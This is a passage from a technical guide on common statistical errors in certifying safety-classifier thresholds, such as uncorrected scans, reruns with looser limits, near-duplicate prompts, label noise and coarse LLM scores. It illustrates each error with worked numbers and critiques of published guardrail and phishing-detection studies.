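If an operator sorts the candidates by their p-values on the calibration set and then runs fixed sequence testing in that order on the same set, the procedure certifies every candidate with a p-value of at most δ, just as testing them all without a correction would. For 20 unrelated candidates just above the limit, the chance of a false certificate is 64%, as in the first section. The operator does no better by dropping all but the best-looking candidate and reporting "a single test".

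*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) analyses the same mistake for average guarantees. When a decision-maker picks a setting from an estimated Pareto frontier, the error estimate for that setting may be too low. The paper's remedy is to estimate the frontier on one part of the data and the chosen setting's error rates on the rest.

The usual sign is a report that gives one sample size for both selection and testing. Another is a grid with odd endpoints, such as 0.437 and 0.912, which may come from the calibration scores. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) discloses that an earlier version of its software searched the whole grid, with endpoints that depended on the data. The published results use a fixed order and stop at the first failure. (For the miss rate of a single score, sorting by p-value only reproduces the natural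 order, so there the mistake is harmless.)

### Changing the limits after a failed run

If no threshold passes at α = 5% and β = 10%, the operator might try again with α = 6%. This is harmless if the threshold stays the same, because a test at 6% passes exactly when the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 6% or lower. The second test only compares the same bound with a looser limit. The same applies to loosening β when the harmful scores alone determine the threshold.

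Rerunning the procedure with a looser α after a failure usually leads to a higher threshold, which brings a new chance of error. Three runs at δ = 5% can together have up to a 15% chance of a false certificate. Adding thresholds or classifiers after a failure has the same effect. Round limits like 5% and 10% are mildly reassuring, but an unexplained limit of 7% is a reason to ask how many runs came before it. The operator can fix the error by using fresh data, or by listing all the limits beforehand and splitting δ between them.

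The failure probability δ also has to stay fixed. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) points out that a confidence interval loses its guarantee if the analyst recomputes it at another level on the same data. Suppose an operator claims 95% confidence when p ≤ 5% and 90% confidence when p lies between 5% and 10%. If each false claim counts as 1/δ, a false claim at 5% counts as 20 and one at 10% counts as 10. For a threshold exactly at the limit, the average count is about 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, whereas a single fixed δ would keep it at 1 or below.

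*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes statistics that keep this average at or below 1 even when the analyst picks δ after seeing the data. They are the inverses of e-values. For a 5% miss limit, one valid e-value for k misses in n examples is

(0.034/0.05)ᵏ × (0.966/0.95)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With the extra freedom, the statistic reaches 20, the value needed for δ = 5%, only if there are at most 34 misses in 1,000, instead of 38. The guarantee also limits a weighted average of false claims rather than the chance of a false claim.

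### Scanning a ratio for any threshold that passes

Some claims limit a ratio whose denominator changes with the threshold, such as the share of released answers that are harmful. This share can rise or fall as the threshold moves.

Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use a score to decide which inputs a simple model may handle in place of a more accurate one. They limit a ratio of this kind, the share of bad substitutions among those inputs. Their algorithm starts at the lowest threshold, which sends everything to the simple model, and moves up until a threshold passes. They call this fixed sequence testing, but that method stops at the first failure. Their scan continues after each failure, so it certifies a threshold if any threshold passes.

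Suppose the score is useless, the true share of bad substitutions is just above a 10% limit at every threshold, and δ = 10%. A threshold can pass only if it sends at least 22 calibration inputs to the simple model. Among the thresholds that send between 22 and 64, the chance that at least one passes is already 17%, which exceeds δ.

In the experiments, which also used δ = 10%, the measured rate exceeded a 10% limit in 7 of 34 cases (21%) and a 5% limit in 36% of cases. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of routed inputs, but a valid bound only becomes looser with fewer examples, which would make violations rarer. One possible cause is the uncorrected scan. Another is that the 34 cases exclude those in which the method routed nothing. The study covered 210 combinations of data set and tolerance, and 7 violations in 210 is only 3%. The small test sets also add random error,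 so the experiments neither confirm nor refute the guarantee.

The fix is to use separate data to choose a strict starting threshold that still lets enough examples through, then test progressively looser thresholds and stop at the first failure. If a claim of "no harmful answers among those released" is based on only ten answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 26%. Readers should therefore ask for the numerator and denominator of every ratio.

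### Recalibrating many times

Each calibration has its own chance of failing. An operator who recalibrates every week on fresh data at δ = 5% could have up to a 93% chance of deploying at least one bad threshold within a year. This is acceptable if the claim covers only the current threshold, but a claim about the whole year requires a smaller failure probability for each calibration. One option is to set the j-th calibration's failure probability to δ/(j(j + 1)), since these probabilities add up to at most δ. The tenth calibration then has a failure probability of 0.045%, and for a 5% miss limit it needs at least 151 harmful examples instead of 59.

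Repeating a calibration until it passes is an error because the final certificate doesn't show the failed attempts. The operator should report how many calibrations they ran, including those that certified nothing.

### Near-duplicates

When a calibration set contains rewordings of the same requests, a common approximation for the effective sample size is the number of examples divided by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of variants per request and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 1,000 examples made from 100 requests and ρ = 0.45, the sample is equivalent to about 198 independent examples. To certify a limit of 5%, the observed miss rate would then have to be no higher than about 2%, rather than the 3.8% allowed if all 1,000 examples were independent.

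*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, sets a threshold that flags at most three of 192 legitimate calibration replies. If the replies were independent, the false-alarm rate would be at most 4.0% with 95% confidence. The test set also has 192 legitimate replies, but they come from only 24 request templates, so the researchers resample whole templates rather than single replies when computing intervals. If replies from the same template always received the same verdict, the test set would be equivalent to 24 independent replies, and even with no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 11.7%.

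A sample size much larger than the number of source prompts is a sign that variants of the same prompt were counted as independent samples. The simplest repair is to keep one randomly chosen variant per prompt, which makes the binomial test valid again but shrinks the sample.

### Wrong labels

Harmless texts labelled as harmful make the miss test too strict, as the section on a single miss limit showed. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, correct for this. Let m₀ be the share of examples labelled harmful that really are harmful, and m₁ the share of truly harmful examples among those labelled harmless. Let U₀(t) and U₁(t) be the shares of the two labelled groups that score below threshold t. The apparent miss rate U₀(t) then exceeds the true one by

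D(t) = (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × [U₁(t) − U₀(t)].

The adjusted umbrella rule computes an upper bound on the apparent miss rate at each threshold, subtracts an estimate of D(t) made from separate data, and selects the highest threshold at which the result is at most α. In the running example, with 2% of the harmful labels wrong, the adjustment lowers the typical false-alarm rate from 16% to about 11.3% if the operator knows the noise level exactly and estimates D(t) without error.

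Overestimating the label noise is dangerous because the rule then subtracts too much. If the operator assumes that 4% of labels are wrong when only 2% are, the typical threshold has a true miss rate of about 5.3%, which breaks the limit. Yao and colleagues found that even unbiased noise estimates fail to give the guarantee, since they are often too high. To keep the guarantee, the operator has to supply a figure that is almost certainly below the true noise rate.

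The correction also assumes that mislabelled examples are a random draw from their true group. This assumption fails if the annotators and the classifier both tend to overlook subtle harm. No formula based on the existing labels can detect the problem, but a second round of labelling by better-informed people might. The sign of this error is a certificate that doesn't mention label quality.

### Scores with only ten values

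A certificate can be valid and still describe a nearly useless classifier. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared how well three models told unwanted emails from legitimate ones. BERT was trained for the task, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o received only a prompt asking for the probability of phishing. Of the 39,935 emails, the researchers kept 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration and tested on 7,991 others.

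The conformal method set its threshold by applying the counting rule of conformal risk control to false alarms. With a 1% limit, the rule flags an email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate calibration emails scored at least as high. The ordinary method used separate validation data to choose a threshold, with a target of 1% false alarms.

| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: misses / false alarms | Conformal threshold: misses / false alarms |
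|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.4% / 0.8% | 0.5% / 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 6.2% / 4.0% | 12.5% / 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 11.3% / 1.5% | 43.6% / 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, one randomized run | 33 | 12.8% / 3.6% | 71.5% / 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, mean of three randomized runs | 105 | 11.8% / 1.9% | 26.8% / 0.5% |

GPT-4o's recall, the share of unwanted emails it caught, fell from 0.887 to 0.564 at every false-alarm limit tested from 0.1% to 1%. These limits all led to the same threshold because one available threshold gave 0.1% false alarms and the next gave 1.5%. At a limit of 5%, recall returned to 0.887.

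Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard ways of rescaling scores into probabilities, changed nothing for the two prompted models because neither method can separate emails with the same score. Ties probably also explain why Claude's ordinary threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. The increase from 1% on 1,705 validation emails to 4.0% on 3,911 test emails is far too large to be chance. A rule that takes the score at the 99th percentile and flags everything at or above it would include every email tied at that score. Counting all the tied emails as flagged when setting the threshold would have avoided much of the excess without conformal methods.

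This guarantee holds on average. For a high-probability guarantee at δ = 5%, the exact test allows 12 false alarms in 2,000 instead of 19. Claude's threshold, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.8% on the test set, would typically produce about 16 and fail. The next threshold has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% but a recall of only 0.729, so when scores are coarse, a slightly stricter test can lower recall by 15 points.

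Averaging three randomized runs recovered much of GPT-4o's recall, but it triples the cost, and the operator has to settle on the procedure before calibrating. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 0.800 with 1.1% false alarms, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw. Bista and colleagues would reject the original GPT-4o scorer at a 1% limit, which seems right.

With BERT, the conformal threshold gave a modest gain. If 2% of emails are unwanted, it reduces false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. The detection results need some caution because 71% of the unwanted emails were spam rather than phishing, and a simple classifier could identify an email's source collection with 97.7% accuracy. The guarantee no longer holds if the kind of input changes. When BERT was calibrated on one collection with a 1% limit on false alarms, it flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another.

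An observed error rate far below its limit is the sign of a coarse score, meaning one with few distinct values. A reader can determine whether the score is coarse by asking for the number of distinct scores and for both error rates at the neighbouring thresholds.

### Youden's index and the lowest harmful score

*Beyond Red-Teaming* uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set both kinds of threshold for three toxicity classifiers, then reports error rates on the same 200 examples.

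An operator can't claim that a Youden threshold meets limits on misses or false alarms until they have tested it on new data. Its accuracy on the data used to choose it is also likely to be overstated. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* examined this with data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. Cutoffs chosen from the data differed from the best cutoff for the whole population and overstated the share of depression cases detected, though less so in larger samples. The cutoff can also vary widely from sample to sample. *Beyond Modified Transudates* studied a blood-analyser test for a disease in cats and recomputed the best Youden cutoff on 3,000 resamples of the data. The middle 95% of cutoffs ranged from 3.62 to 17.42.

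Setting the threshold at the lowest harmful score supports a valid claim if the operator chose this rule in advance and the examples are independent. With 100 harmful examples, the true miss rate is at most 3.0% with 95% confidence. The Llama-based classifier flagged 3 of the 100 harmless examples, so its false alarm rate is at most 7.6% with the same confidence. If the limits had been fixed beforehand, the two-walk method would even have certified this section's opening claim of 5% misses and 10% false alarms. At their own lowest-score thresholds, the BERT classifier flagged 59 of the 100 harmless examples and the GPT-2 classifier flagged 83.

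The certificate doesn't justify a claim of zero misses. Among 10,000 harmful records, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, each below both of that model's thresholds. This doesn't contradict the 3.0% bound, which would allow up to 300 misses, but the paper gives only the lowest scores, not the number of misses.

### Automatic searches over guardrail settings

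*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested all 48 combinations of a chatbot's safety instructions and filter settings on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak attempts and 50 harmless requests. An optimizer then ran 24 trials with 10 prompts of each kind and retested the best five settings on the full sets. It found settings about as good as the best from the full search in roughly an eighth of the time.

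The study's results can support a claim that the optimizer searches efficiently, but they can't certify the best setting it found. Even if a setting had stopped all 50 malware requests, the upper bound on the success rate of such requests would still be 12.8% after a Bonferroni correction for 48 settings. In the settings reported in detail, 38% or more of the requests succeeded.

Chance also affects the ranking. The filter called "mild" blocks answers with a harm score of at least 0.5, while the "strict" one blocks only those at 0.8 or above, so the mild filter can't let more harm through than the strict one on the same answers. Yet the measured malware success rate without safety instructions was 44% with the mild filter and 38% with the strict one. The chatbot generated new answers for each setting, which probably explains the difference of three requests. The same classifier was also both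 the filter and the judge, so any harmful answer it missed counted as safe.

To certify the winner, the operator would need one further test on new prompts, with labels from people or from a different classifier.

### When nothing passes

A bad starting point can leave the certified set empty, so it is an error to conclude from an empty set alone that no safe threshold exists. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, the tests with a correction accepted thresholds in 17 runs, but the accepted range began at the lowest threshold in only one of them. In the other 16, an upward walk from the lowest threshold at the same level would have certified nothing. To claim that no safe threshold exists, the operator has to pass the reversed tests from the section on joint limits.

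### Repeating the procedure on many splits

A reader with access to the data can check the whole procedure by splitting the labelled examples at random into two halves, running every selection step on one half, measuring the error rates on the other, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The share of splits with a violation should be roughly δ or less. Splits that certify no threshold count as successes, but the violation rate among the rest is also worth reporting.

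The measured share of splits that exceed the miss limit can be too high even for a valid procedure, because the second half is itself a sample. Suppose 2,000 harmful examples are split in half and the umbrella rule allows 38 misses in the first 1,000. The second half has more than 50 misses in about 10% of splits, although the true miss rate exceeds 5% less than half as often. A result of 10% is therefore not a sign of an error here, but 30% would be.

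The splits also share one pool of data, so 1,000 splits are far from 1,000 independent trials. Bista and colleagues drew calibration sets of different sizes from their 2,000 legitimate emails. For BERT, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to zero with all 2,000. It reached zero only because every draw of 2,000 is the same set. Fresh sets of that size would give a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

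Splitting the data in half can't reveal wrong labels or a change in the inputs, because both halves have the same faults. It also misses near-duplicates unless the reader keeps all variants of a prompt in the same half. Simulated scores provide a second check. If the reader sets every candidate threshold's true error rate just above the limit, a valid procedure certifies any of them in at most a fraction δ of simulations. A scan that doesn't correct for testing many thresholds will usually exceed that fraction.

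### What a report must state

- The two limits and the failure probability, when the operator fixed them, and whether the stated confidence covers both limits together.
- Whether the guarantee holds with high probability or only on average.
- The candidates, their order, the correction, and which data the operator used to choose them.
- The number of harmful and harmless examples, the number of separate sources behind them, and the misses and false alarms at the deployed threshold.
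- Who labelled the examples and how often a second annotator disagreed.
- The number of distinct scores, and the error rates at the thresholds on either side.
- The exact version of the classifier and its prompt, and every earlier run, including those that certified nothing.
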